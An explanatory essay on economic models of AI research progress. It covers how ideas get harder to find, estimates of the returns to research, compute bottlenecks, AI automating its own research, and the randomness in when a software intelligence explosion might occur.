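Yet the number of past records doesn't help predict the next one. The chance that trial 101 beats the previous hundred is 1/101 whether the developer has set two records or nine. The number of records depends only on the order of those hundred results, which doesn't affect whether trial 101 beats them all. The rate of new records falls with total effort, much as if it followed a schedule known in advance. With the list of 1,000 candidates, by contrast, the count mattered and the average rate stayed constant.

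Exhaustion comes back once we look at the sizes of the records, because a big jump raises the bar for everything after it. Kortum shows that the average percentage gain from a record stays the same at every level of technology only if the ideas follow a Pareto distribution. The log sizes then have an exponential distribution. If their mean is $s$, and we measure capability $A$ from the bottom of the distribution, a trial beats the current best with probability

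$$A^{-1/s}.$$

If a new record typically improves on the last by about 20%, so that $s = \ln 1.2 = 0.18$, a 20% improvement divides the chance of success by $e$, or 2.7, and a lucky 44% improvement divides it by 7.4.

This keeps the spread remarkably narrow. Evenson and Kislev give the variance of the best of $n$ exponential draws, which for log capability is

$$s^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right).$$

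The sum never exceeds 1.645, so the standard deviation levels off at $1.28s$. In the example, one standard deviation is a factor of 1.26, however long the search goes on. The earlier formula for random sizes would give a factor of 1.71 after 100 trials, and more later. It assumes that sizes don't affect the count, but here a developer with unusually large records tends to have fewer of them.

Evenson and Kislev got the idea from the history of sugarcane. A breeding station in Barbados crossed plants at random from 1880 to 1939. This produced ten important varieties between 1902 and 1912, one between 1914 and 1928, and one important and three minor ones between 1928 and 1939. In 1929 the station also began crossing plants deliberately for the traits it wanted, which produced 14 important varieties within ten years. Over that decade, random crossing needed about 13,000 seedlings for each successful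 variety, while deliberate crossing needed 1,800 for each of the first five and 2,700 for each of the next nine.

This is good evidence for exhaustion within one method. Both programmes ran at the same station in the same years, so changes in funding or weather can't easily explain the difference. But the new programme slowed far less than the record law predicts. Its first five varieties took about 9,000 seedlings, and the next nine took about 24,000 more. If each variety had to beat all earlier ones, we would expect those extra seedlings to give $\ln(33{,}300/9{,}000)$, or about 1.3, further successes. The record law probably fits sugarcane poorly because a variety can succeed by suiting one soil or climate. AI research also has many separate targets, so $\log n$ is likely to be too pessimistic there.

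### How much harder do ideas get?

Economists summarise exhaustion with an *idea production function*, which Li and colleagues use in this form:

$$\dot{A} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

Here $A$ is software quality, $\dot{A}$ is its increase per unit of time, and $E$ is research effort. The exponent $\lambda$ (no longer the rate of improvement) measures the returns to having more researchers at once. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress. The exponent $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing by $A$ makes this clearer:

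$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

At fixed effort, each doubling of $A$ divides the proportional pace of progress by $2^\beta$. For the developer that starts at 0.5 improvements per month, each multiplying $A$ by 1.2, the monthly rate after $n$ improvements is $0.5 \times 1.2^{-\beta n}$. With $\beta = 1$, four improvements are enough to halve the rate.

The record model with Pareto ideas is the special case with $\beta = 1/s$ and $\lambda = 1$, because each unit of effort succeeds with probability $A^{-1/s}$ and a success adds $s$ to log capability on average. If a typical record raised capability by about 20%, $\beta$ would be 5.5, which is very severe exhaustion. For $\beta$ to be 1, a typical record would have to multiply capability by 2.7.

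Progress stays at a constant pace when $E^\lambda$ grows as fast as $A^\beta$. If effort grows at rate $g_E$ and technology at rate $g_A$, this means

$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{g_E}{g_A}.$$

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) contains the best-known measurements of this kind, with $\lambda$ set to 1. It divides the growth rate of a technology by the effective number of researchers working on it, and follows this ratio over time for various industries, products and firms. Research effort rose substantially while the ratio fell sharply. The standard example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Sustaining the doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

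The table shows $\beta$ from one of their robustness checks, in which the wage used to convert research spending into researchers grows one percentage point faster each year. This makes effort grow more slowly, which lowers the estimates of $\beta$. The last column, $2^\beta$, is the factor by which effort has to rise for each doubling of the technology.

| Field | Period | $\beta$ | Effort needed per doubling |
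|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 1971–2014 | 0.2 | × 1.15 |
| US agriculture | 1970–2007 | 1.6 | × 3.0 |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 2.5 | × 5.7 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 3.8 to 6.4 | × 14 to × 84 |

Moore's law, the famous case of ideas getting harder to find, has the lowest $\beta$. Chip research got much harder per year mainly because chips improved so much each year. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a survey of this research from What's New Under the Sun, gives two years as the doubling time in Moore's law, which makes about 21.5 doublings between 1971 and 2014. The number of researchers grew 18-fold over those doublings, which is only 14% per doubling.

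Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, reasonably asks why this specification should be the benchmark for "harder". Density rose about three-million-fold over the period, so the number of transistors each researcher added per year rose enormously. If an idea means a fixed number of extra transistors, ideas became far easier to find. Even among percentage measures, using the square of $A$ instead of $A$ halves $\beta$, so we should be careful about comparing corn with computer chips. The percentage version is the relevant one for forecasting improvements that multiply capability, but it still needs a fixed measure of capability.

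A more serious criticism is that Bloom and colleagues inferred what happened to ideas from data on research effort and growth. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) object that this inference works only if more ideas always mean proportionally more growth. They linked patents to census records for US firms from 1977 to 2021 and studied separately how research effort produces ideas and how ideas produce growth.

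Patents per dollar of inflation-adjusted research spending rose between 1977 and 2017 across all firms, although they fell among publicly traded companies. Fort and colleagues also estimated how a firm's patents respond when it spends more on research. The elasticity rose from 0.26 to 0.48, so a firm that doubled its spending would get about 20% more patents at the start of the period and 39% more at the end. This elasticity corresponds to $\lambda$. A positive $\beta$ should appear as a decline in patenting after allowing for research spending, and they found a significant decline in only two of 18 versions of the analysis. The link from patents to productivity held steady, but the growth that firms achieved for reasons unrelated to their own patents fell.

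These results weaken the claim that the whole economy is running out of ideas. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents miss many ideas, but they found similar patterns in citations and in breakthrough patents. However, their results provide little evidence about exhaustion within one field. Over the period, the share of breakthrough patents that came from manufacturing firms fell from 73% to 12%, while firms in information, management and professional services took their place. An economy can keep finding ideas by moving to new fields as old ones are exhausted, just as the Barbados breeders moved to a new method. Someone forecasting a single line of AI research can't assume that such a move will happen.

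### Estimates for AI software

Li and colleagues use central estimates by Chan and colleagues for AI software, with $\beta = 1.01$ and $\lambda = 1.40$. Each doubling of software quality then halves the proportional pace of further progress if effort stays fixed. Effort would have to rise by a factor of $2^{1.01/1.40}$, or 1.65, to restore the earlier pace. That increase is larger than the one for Moore's law and much smaller than the one for the whole economy, though the measures differ.

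From steady growth, we can estimate only the ratio of $\beta$ to $\lambda$, because the formula for $\beta$ contains both. Estimating them separately requires other data, such as data from periods when effort grew unusually fast or slowly. The ratio is also sensitive to the measured speed of progress. Forethought cites an estimate that the efficiency of training language models doubled every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 14 months. For the same growth in effort, a doubling time of 14 months gives a $\beta$ 2.8 times as large as a doubling time of 5 months.

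Effort is also hard to measure. Forethought measures it by the number of human researchers, and judges that AI software has probably improved faster than this number has grown. Whether automated AI research would speed up or slow down depends largely on that comparison. If experiments also need computing power, and computing power has grown faster than staff, then true effort has grown faster than headcount and the true $\beta$ is higher.

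Averages also hide large differences between problems. Forethought describes a study that grouped algorithms in general into classes by the problem they solve. For problems with very large datasets, close to half of the classes saw basically no gain in efficiency over several decades. About a quarter doubled their efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled it in less than a year. Some of the classes without gains had probably reached the best possible method early, while others may have attracted little work. A developer can't tell from a single $\beta$ for software which kind of class it is working on.

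### Growing effort can hide exhaustion

The exhaustion argument is about the rate of progress for a given amount of effort, so the simplest reply, that progress hasn't slowed, doesn't refute it. The reply does matter for forecasts, though. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) starts from the fact that US research employment rose sixfold over four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. Its model of record-breaking fits this pattern because the rate of new records depends on current effort divided by all past effort. If effort grows exponentially, that ratio settles at a constant.

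The same model shows what happens when effort stops growing. If it had grown at a rate $g$ per year and then stays flat, the rate of records after $T$ more years is

$$\frac{g}{1 + gT}.$$

If research effort grows at a rate $g$ and then levels off, the rate of improvements halves after $1/g$ years. A sixfold rise in effort over forty years is growth of about 4.5% a year, so halving would take 22 years. In a field that had doubled its effort every two years, it would take 2.9 years. Fast growth in effort makes progress more vulnerable to a funding freeze, so a forecaster who sees a steady record of improvements also needs to know how fast the field had to grow to produce it.

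### Measures with a ceiling

Progress can also appear to slow because of how we measure it. Cowen points out that the best language models already give near-perfect answers to a wide range of questions, and that those answers won't get much better. For example, a model that already counts the letters in a word correctly can't become more accurate at that task. Cowen expects people to complain about slow progress because they take for granted what models already do well, but he doesn't mean this as pessimism about AI.

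Most benchmarks have a ceiling of this kind at 100%. Suppose each of the developer's improvements raises the odds of a correct answer by 20%. Starting from a score of 50%, one improvement adds 4.5 percentage points. Starting from 95%, it adds 0.8. If an analyst records only gains of at least one point, improvements stop appearing in the list once the score passes about 94%. The gaps then seem to grow without limit, although equally large improvements still arrive every two months on average.

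A plateau on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that ideas are running out. The same slowdown on harder tests would be stronger evidence. Forethought also distinguishes doing old tasks with less computing power from doing new tasks, and argues that most of AI's growing economic importance in the past decade came from new tasks. A measure of efficiency at a fixed task does not count new tasks.

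### What refills the pool

The strongest objection is to the third step, that discoveries don't bring enough new ideas within reach. Kortum's 1994 model assumes this step, since research successes in it never improve the pool of undiscovered techniques. He says he left such spillovers out for simplicity, not because he thought them unimportant. In the published version, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, he says spillovers from past research can't have been too powerful, or patents per researcher wouldn't have declined. But Fort and colleagues found that patents per research dollar rose among all firms, which puts that limit on spillovers in doubt.

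We can put a number on the objection by letting each find add $m$ new ideas to the pool on average. After $n$ finds, the expected total rate is

$$b\,(K - n + mn).$$

A pool of 25 ideas with $b = 0.02$ starts with a rate of 0.5 finds per month. After ten finds, the rate is 0.3 if nothing refills the pool, 0.4 if $m = 0.5$, and still 0.5 if $m = 1$. If $m$ is above 1, the rate tends to rise with each find, which is momentum rather than exhaustion. The third step of the argument is therefore a claim that $m$ is less than 1. Examples of discoveries that led to other discoveries can't refute it, because they only show that $m$ is above zero.

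New ideas may also come from outside, such as from basic science or larger computers. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the scale of training, which suggests that bigger computers can make it worth finding methods that were of little use before. In Evenson and Kislev's model, basic research shifts the distribution that applied researchers search. If basic research advances at a constant pace, applied progress eventually settles at the same pace. More applied researchers close part of the gap between theory and practice, but they don't raise the long-run growth rate.

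The pool model has the same property. Suppose 0.5 new ideas come within reach per month, at random times, and researchers find each available idea at a rate of $b = 0.02$ per month. The pool then settles at about 25 ideas, and the rate of improvement settles at 0.5 per month. Doubling $b$ temporarily speeds up discoveries and shrinks the pool, after which the rate returns to 0.5. Once the pool has settled, discoveries form a Poisson process, because each idea becomes available at a random time and waits an independent time to be found. Each discovery still removes an idea from the pool, but an outsider who sees only the discoveries can't use them to predict when the next will come.

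Cheaper experiments also make more improvements worth pursuing. Evenson and Kislev call a technology exhausted when even a single trial is no longer worth its cost, and they stress that a fall in cost can reopen the search. In their exponential model, halving the cost of a trial extends the search by only 0.69 of an average improvement, and making trials ten times cheaper extends it by 2.3.

New paradigms can do much more, as deliberate crossing did in Barbados, but they arrive irregularly, which makes the number of improvements harder to forecast. Suppose new paradigms arrive in a Poisson process, one every 20 months on average, and each opens up ten improvements that researchers use up quickly. The average is again 18 improvements in three years, but the standard deviation is about 13, compared with 4.2 for a constant rate, and there is a 17% chance that no paradigm arrives in that time.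 As with the pool of unknown size, this uncertainty widens the forecast more than exhaustion narrows it.

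## The argument that progress speeds up further progress

Progress could build momentum in four ways. In the pool model, the rate of improvement is the number of available ideas multiplied by $b$, the speed at which researchers find each one. If each find brings more than one new idea within reach, the pool grows and improvements come faster. An improvement can also raise $b$ by giving researchers better tools, attracting money and staff, or producing an AI system that does some of the research.

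Exhaustion continues even when each improvement speeds up research. In the earlier pool of 25 ideas, where each find added half a new one on average, ten finds lowered the rate from 0.5 improvements per month to 0.4. If every find had also made researchers 2.3% faster, the rate would still be 0.5. An outsider would see steady progress, although the pool had shrunk by a fifth. We therefore need to know how strong momentum is compared with exhaustion, which examples of momentum alone don't show.

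### Ideas that lead to other ideas

In his 1998 paper *Recombinant Growth*, the economist Martin Weitzman modelled new ideas as combinations of two old ones. Each new idea can be paired with every existing one, so an eleventh idea adds ten pairs and a 101st adds a hundred. If one pair in 50 gives something useful, each new idea after the first fifty or so leads on average to more than one other, and the supply of new ideas never runs out.

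But the developer still has to test the pairs. If it can test 25 a month and one in 50 works, it averages 0.5 improvements a month whether a thousand pairs are waiting or a million. Weitzman reached a similar conclusion about whole economies, where people's capacity to work through the combinations eventually limits growth. Recombination can therefore remove exhaustion without creating momentum.

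*The Dynamics of Correlated Novelties*, a 2014 paper by Francesca Tria, Vittorio Loreto, Vito Servedio and Steven Strogatz, models how one discovery leads to another by drawing balls from an urn:

1. The urn starts with $N_0$ balls, each of a different colour.
2. Draw a ball at random, note its colour, and return it with $\rho$ extra balls of the same colour.
3. If that colour has never come up before, also add $\nu + 1$ balls, each in a brand-new colour.
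4. Draw again.

After $t$ draws that have produced $D$ new colours, $N_0 + \nu D$ balls have colours that nobody has drawn yet. The chance that the next draw gives a new colour is

$$\frac{N_0 + \nu D}{N_0 + \rho t + (\nu+1)D}.$$

Suppose $N_0 = 5$, $\nu = 1$ and $\rho = 2$. A history with 12 new colours in its first 100 draws has a 7.4% chance of another on the next draw, while a history with 22 has a 10.8% chance. This is momentum, since more past discoveries mean a higher rate now. But familiar colours accumulate faster than new ones. By draw 400, the chance in a typical history has dropped to about 4.6%, so the average wait gets longer even though each discovery makes the next more likely. In the long run, the number of new colours grows as $t^{\nu/\rho}$, here the square root of $t$, so doubling the number of discoveries takes four times as many draws.

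Even when $\nu$ is larger than $\rho$, the share of draws that give something new settles at a constant, $(\nu-\rho)/(\nu+1)$. Discoveries therefore keep speeding up only if researchers make more and more draws each month.

Tria and colleagues compared their model with records of words in books, songs played on Last.fm, edits to Wikipedia and tags on a bookmarking site. Novelties cluster more in these records than in shuffled copies of them. But a listener's first song by a band is new only to that listener, so this is weak evidence about inventions.

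### Tools, money and talent

Better tools let researchers try more ideas. The NanoGPT speedrun is an unusually direct example, because a faster training run is also a faster experiment. Training time has fallen from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, so researchers can test 31 ideas on the same eight chips in the time that one used to take.

Most tools speed up only part of the work. Several AI researchers told Forethought that GitHub Copilot, a program that completes lines of code, roughly doubled their productivity while programming. For someone who programs half the time, that saves a quarter of the working day and makes the whole job 1.33 times as fast. Even if a tool made programming instant, that person's whole job would go only twice as fast.

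Success also attracts money, computers and people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites estimates that staff at leading AI companies has grown 2.3- to 2.4-fold a year since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some of that growth is surely a response to ChatGPT's success, though funding can also rise for reasons unrelated to the last improvement.

We can work out how strong this response has to be. In the idea production function from the last section, the proportional pace of progress is $\dot{A}/A = A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$. Suppose that a 1% rise in software quality $A$ attracts $\varphi$% more research effort $E$. Then

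$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} \propto A^{\lambda\varphi - \beta},$$

and progress speeds up only if $\varphi$ is greater than $\beta/\lambda$. With the estimates $\beta = 1.01$ and $\lambda = 1.40$, the threshold is 0.72, so each doubling of software quality has to attract about 65% more effort. If it attracts less, the extra money softens exhaustion without overcoming it.

A company whose research staff more than doubles every year might meet this requirement for a while. But to sustain 2.4-fold annual growth for ten years, a company with 1,000 researchers would need to expand to more than six million.

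### When AI does the research

Developers could get around the shortage of people by copying AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many AI systems one company could run as researchers. OpenAI's computers can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens, or fragments of text, per day. Models in one benchmark of AI research used about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will need about as much computing power to run as today's.

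Once AI does all the research, effort depends on software quality itself. If an improvement makes AI cheaper to run, twice the quality means twice as many copies on the same computers. If it makes AI more capable instead, Chan and colleagues assume that a doubling is worth as much as twice the researchers, which they admit is questionable. In both cases $E = kA$ for some constant $k$, and so

$$\dot{A} = A^{1-\beta}(kA)^{\lambda} = k^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}, \qquad \frac{\dot{A}}{A} = k^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

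The proportional pace rises with $A$ if $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, or equivalently if

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1.$$

This is the earlier condition with $\varphi = 1$. The momentum comes from $\lambda$ and the exhaustion from $\beta$, and $r$ indicates which is stronger. Each of our developer's improvements multiplies capability by 1.2. Under the central estimates, each one raises the rate of improvement by 29% through extra research effort and lowers it by 17% because ideas get harder to find, for a net gain of 7.4%. After ten improvements, the rate has risen from 0.5 to 1.02 per month. With a fixed human staff and the same $\beta$, it would have dropped to 0.08.

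Economists call $r$ the returns to research because it is also meaningful while humans do the research. If effort grows steadily, $A^{\beta}$ grows in proportion to $E^{\lambda}$, so software quality doubles $r$ times each time cumulative effort doubles.

Forethought gives an example in which AI researchers each write one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the computer that ran one AI researcher can now run two. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If the second and third doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but $r$ is 0.63 in the first and 1.71 in the second. The tipping point between slowing down and speeding up is where each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last.

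An $r$ below 1 doesn't rule out a burst of fast progress. Forethought considers a case where $r$ is 0.7 and automation has already cut the doubling time of software to a month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the one before, but software improves about 30-fold in just under a year.

When $r$ is above 1, how quickly progress accelerates depends on $\lambda - \beta$, which equals $\lambda(1 - 1/r)$, and not on $r$ alone. With Chan and colleagues' values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and a field that starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months is moving ten times as fast after about 17 months. Their $\lambda$ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and Tadepalli both cap $\lambda$ at 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate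 some of each other's work.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a median of 0.3 for the corresponding exponent, after allowing for fixed computing power. With the same $r$ of 1.39, each doubling would then take 94% as long as the last, and reaching ten times the initial pace would take about 40 doublings and six years. That many doublings would be a trillion-fold improvement. Forethought guesses that software can improve somewhere between a million-fold and $10^{16}$-fold after full automation, so it might reach its limit before progress became ten times as fast as it was initially.

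Ord points out that if $\dot{A}$ is proportional to $A\log A$, progress keeps accelerating but stays finite at every date, whereas in the power-law model it becomes infinite in finite time whenever $r$ exceeds 1.

### How large is $r$?

Researchers usually estimate $r$ by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, using the number of researchers as a proxy for effort. Forethought's earlier report draws on estimates from the research group Epoch AI. For image recognition, efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and the estimated $r$ is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems.

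In its later report, Forethought starts from image recognition and adjusts the number for fully automated research on a fixed stock of computers:

| Adjustment | $r$ after it |
|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency of training image recognition systems | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes systems more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other gains after the main training run | 4 |
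| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Bigger computers no longer open up new methods | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The final number is close to the first only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. Forethought allows a factor of three either way, which gives a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and puts the probability that progress would accelerate at about 60%. That probability follows from the chosen range, since 58% of it lies above 1 on a logarithmic scale.

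In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published newer estimates with Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research effort by the number of different authors who had published in a field. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields to get their own central values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$. Tadepalli's model requires the efficiency of running AI, which determines how many AI researchers fit on a given set of computers. The best estimate of this efficiency covers only a few models over a short period, so he pools it with three estimates of training efficiency.

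| Estimate | What it covers | Central $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Forethought | automated research, fixed computers | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | efficiency of running AI, estimated partly from training | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1. For Ho and Whitfill's third field, the range runs from 0.38 to 2.71. The estimates also use the same method and overlapping data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

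The most serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period. Chan and colleagues warn that some gains credited to software may have come from bigger computers, in which case $r$ would be lower once computing power stopped growing. Work by Gundlach and colleagues shows how much this could matter. They traced a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but Tadepalli notes that 2,700-fold of it came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The other changes account for a gain of only 2.6-fold. If only those counted, efficiency would have grown by about 9% a year, and $r$ would be about 0.1.

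That is probably too pessimistic, because researchers with fixed computers could still look for new methods that suit the large machines they already have. Most estimates also leave out gains made after the main training run. They count many mediocre researchers as equal to one brilliant one, so a more capable AI might add more to research than these estimates imply.

### Not enough computers for experiments

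Even a huge AI workforce needs computing power to test its ideas. How much this matters depends on how easily extra thinking can replace experiments. Suppose research labour grows a hundredfold while computing power stays fixed. If research input is the product of the two, each raised to the power of one half, as in Forethought's median case, it rises tenfold. If it is instead their harmonic mean, which makes them harder to substitute for each other, it rises 1.98-fold and can never rise more than twofold. Momentum then dies out however large the workforce gets, and exhaustion slows progress.

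In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, which nobody knows. If they do, according to Chan and colleagues' summary, the data suggest that AI software can't set off an intelligence explosion.

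One reply is that better algorithms let experiments need less compute. Forethought argues that if researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, each of them could run experiments at that scale. But this doesn't solve the problem by itself if experiments have to keep up with the frontier, because better algorithms make experiments and frontier training runs more efficient in the same proportion.

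A better reply is that researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computing power. If the same loss applied to each further tenfold cut, a workforce a hundred times larger, sharing the same computers, would still progress 36 times as fast. But researchers who have never worked with so little computing power may misjudge its effect, and small experiments may miss methods that only help at large scale.

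Training a new model also takes months, which might limit how quickly one generation can build the next even if $r$ is well above 1.

### Tasks that resist automation

The assumption $E = kA$ requires AI to do all the research. If people still have to do some of it, they hold up everything else. Tadepalli derives the most research that $L$ human researchers could achieve if AI did a share $q$ of the tasks at no cost:

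$$\frac{L}{(1-q)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how well progress on one task makes up for a lack of progress on another, with $\sigma = 0$ meaning that it can't at all. Tadepalli's baseline is $\sigma = 0.61$. The table shows the largest possible speed-up of research effort.

| Share of tasks automated | $\sigma = 0$ | $\sigma = 0.61$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 370 |
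| 99% | 100 | 130,000 |

A few tasks that are hard to automate don't have to stop an acceleration, as long as their share of the work keeps shrinking fast enough. Tadepalli measures how fast it shrinks using METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. From the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that humans still do. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to software.

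This gives a second version of $r$, for capability, with a central estimate of 3.45 and a wide range, from 0.60 to 8.22. Self-sustaining acceleration requires both this $r$ and the one for efficiency to exceed 1. If AI only becomes more capable, the same computers have to cover more tasks without supplying more labour. The tasks that humans still do would limit progress if AI only became more efficient.

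Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the ranges for his inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose and his model leaves out computing power for experiments. The result depended heavily on efficiency, which was the weaker condition in 80% of the draws. Among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, none produced a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% among the fifth with the fastest.

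His capability estimate relies heavily on task length being a good measure of difficulty. Some short tasks may be hard to automate for other reasons. Chan and colleagues report, for instance, that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that delegating work to AI is speeding up the company's research, but that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor. However, the figures that AI companies publish mostly measure how much of the work AI does, and give little indication of how much faster the research goes. Anthropic reports that the AI-written share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI handled 1% of the company's research and development largely by itself, with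 only broad human supervision. By August, that share had risen to 26%.

Anthropic weights the tasks in the second figure, 26%, by the staff time they take, so we can use that figure in Tadepalli's formula. If AI did that 26% of the work at no cost and gave no help with the rest, research effort would grow at most 1.35-fold with $\sigma = 0$ and 2.2-fold with $\sigma = 0.61$. Either gain would happen only once, but momentum requires each further improvement to add enough effort to outweigh exhaustion.

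Suppose AI supplies a share $w$ of all research effort, the human staff is fixed, and human and AI effort can replace each other. A 1% improvement in software then raises total effort by only $w$%, so $w$ takes the place of $\varphi$ in the earlier condition. Progress accelerates only if $w$ exceeds $1/r$, which is 72% for Chan and colleagues' estimates and 93% for an $r$ of 1.07. Below that share, research is faster than it would be without AI, but progress still slows as ideas get harder to find, unless the developer adds staff or computers.

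No one has published a figure for $w$. Li and colleagues report that OpenAI measured 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every human workday in mid-August 2026. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, $w$ would be 76%, just above the lower threshold. If it were worth a tenth as much, $w$ would be 24%. Li and colleagues caution that such figures don't measure effective research labour, and that more computing power accounts for part of the increase.

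*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 paper by nine economists, tries to estimate the strength of the whole loop. Chan and colleagues conclude from it that productivity gains haven't yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though gains from newer systems are probably getting close. Two of the economists sound less certain in a summary for METR (2026). They call their estimates very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out either a long and rapid acceleration or one that fizzles out. They are least sure how much a more capable model raises the rate of algorithmic progress. Chan and colleagues argue that outsiders can't measure this without knowing how AI companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and the computers that run AI researchers.

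## The date of an intelligence explosion when improvements come at random

Once AI does all the research, the smooth equation from the last section gives capability a single path. With Chan and colleagues' central values and a starting pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, capability reaches infinity after 16.6 months. Chan and colleagues treat this as the point where the equation stops applying, not as a prediction. The date is still a convenient summary of how soon progress becomes extremely fast, but a smooth equation can't show how much luck might change it.

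Li and colleagues answer this in their October 2026 preprint by turning the smooth path back into a series of jumps. Each improvement multiplies capability $A$ by $1+h$. The wait for the next one is exponentially distributed, with a rate proportional to $A^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon = \lambda - \beta$, or 0.39 with Chan and colleagues' values.

### Adding up shorter and shorter waits

With these values, as we saw, each of our developer's improvements raises its rate by 7.4%. From a start of 0.5 per month, the expected waits are 2 months, 1.86 months, 1.73 months and so on. In general, if the first expected wait is $w$, each improvement multiplies the following ones by

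$$q = (1+h)^{-\varepsilon}.$$

The time until capability becomes infinite is the sum of all the waits:

$$T = w\left(e_0 + q\,e_1 + q^2 e_2 + \dots\right),$$

where the $e_n$ are independent exponential draws, each with mean 1 and variance 1. The means form one geometric series and the variances another:

$$E[T] = w(1 + q + q^2 + \dots) = \frac{w}{1-q}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(T) = w^2(1 + q^2 + q^4 + \dots) = \frac{w^2}{1-q^2}.$$

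The coefficient of variation is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{1+q}}.$$

For our developer, the total wait has a mean of 29 months and a standard deviation of 5.5 months, or 19% of the mean. The first ten waits account for half of the mean and three quarters of the variance because the later waits are shorter.

If $\varepsilon$ were zero, every wait would average two months and the sum would be infinite. If it were negative, the waits would get longer. An explosion is therefore certain in this model when $r$ exceeds 1 and impossible otherwise, as in the smooth equation. Li and colleagues prove that this holds even when improvements vary in size. The randomness of the waits affects when an explosion happens but not whether it does, though we may still be uncertain about $\varepsilon$.

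Most of the preprint's timing formulas are not new, and readers can check the mean and variance by hand. Its weak points are its inputs, especially the size of an improvement.

### Many small improvements or a few large ones

To compare improvements of different sizes, Li and colleagues start every version with the same expected growth in log capability, equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. Small improvements therefore have to arrive more often than large ones.

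| Size of each improvement | First expected wait | Mean date (months) | Standard deviation / mean | 5–95% range (months) | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 16.7 | 4% | 15.5–17.9 | almost zero |
| 10% | 19 days | 17.0 | 14% | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| doubling | 4.5 months | 19.0 | 37% | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| tenfold | 15 months | 25.2 | 65% | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

Li and colleagues stress that these are illustrations, not forecasts, but the illustrations show how strongly the spread depends on the size of each improvement. With 1% improvements, the date is a sum of hundreds of small independent waits, so long and short waits mostly cancel out. The first wait contributes a share $1-q^2$ of the variance, which is under 1% for 1% improvements, 42% when each improvement is a doubling, and 83% when each is a tenfold jump. With tenfold jumps, then, most of the uncertainty about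 the date is uncertainty about when the first jump will come.

The ranges also extend further toward later dates than toward earlier ones, because one long wait early on is enough to make the explosion late, while an early explosion requires several short waits in a row.

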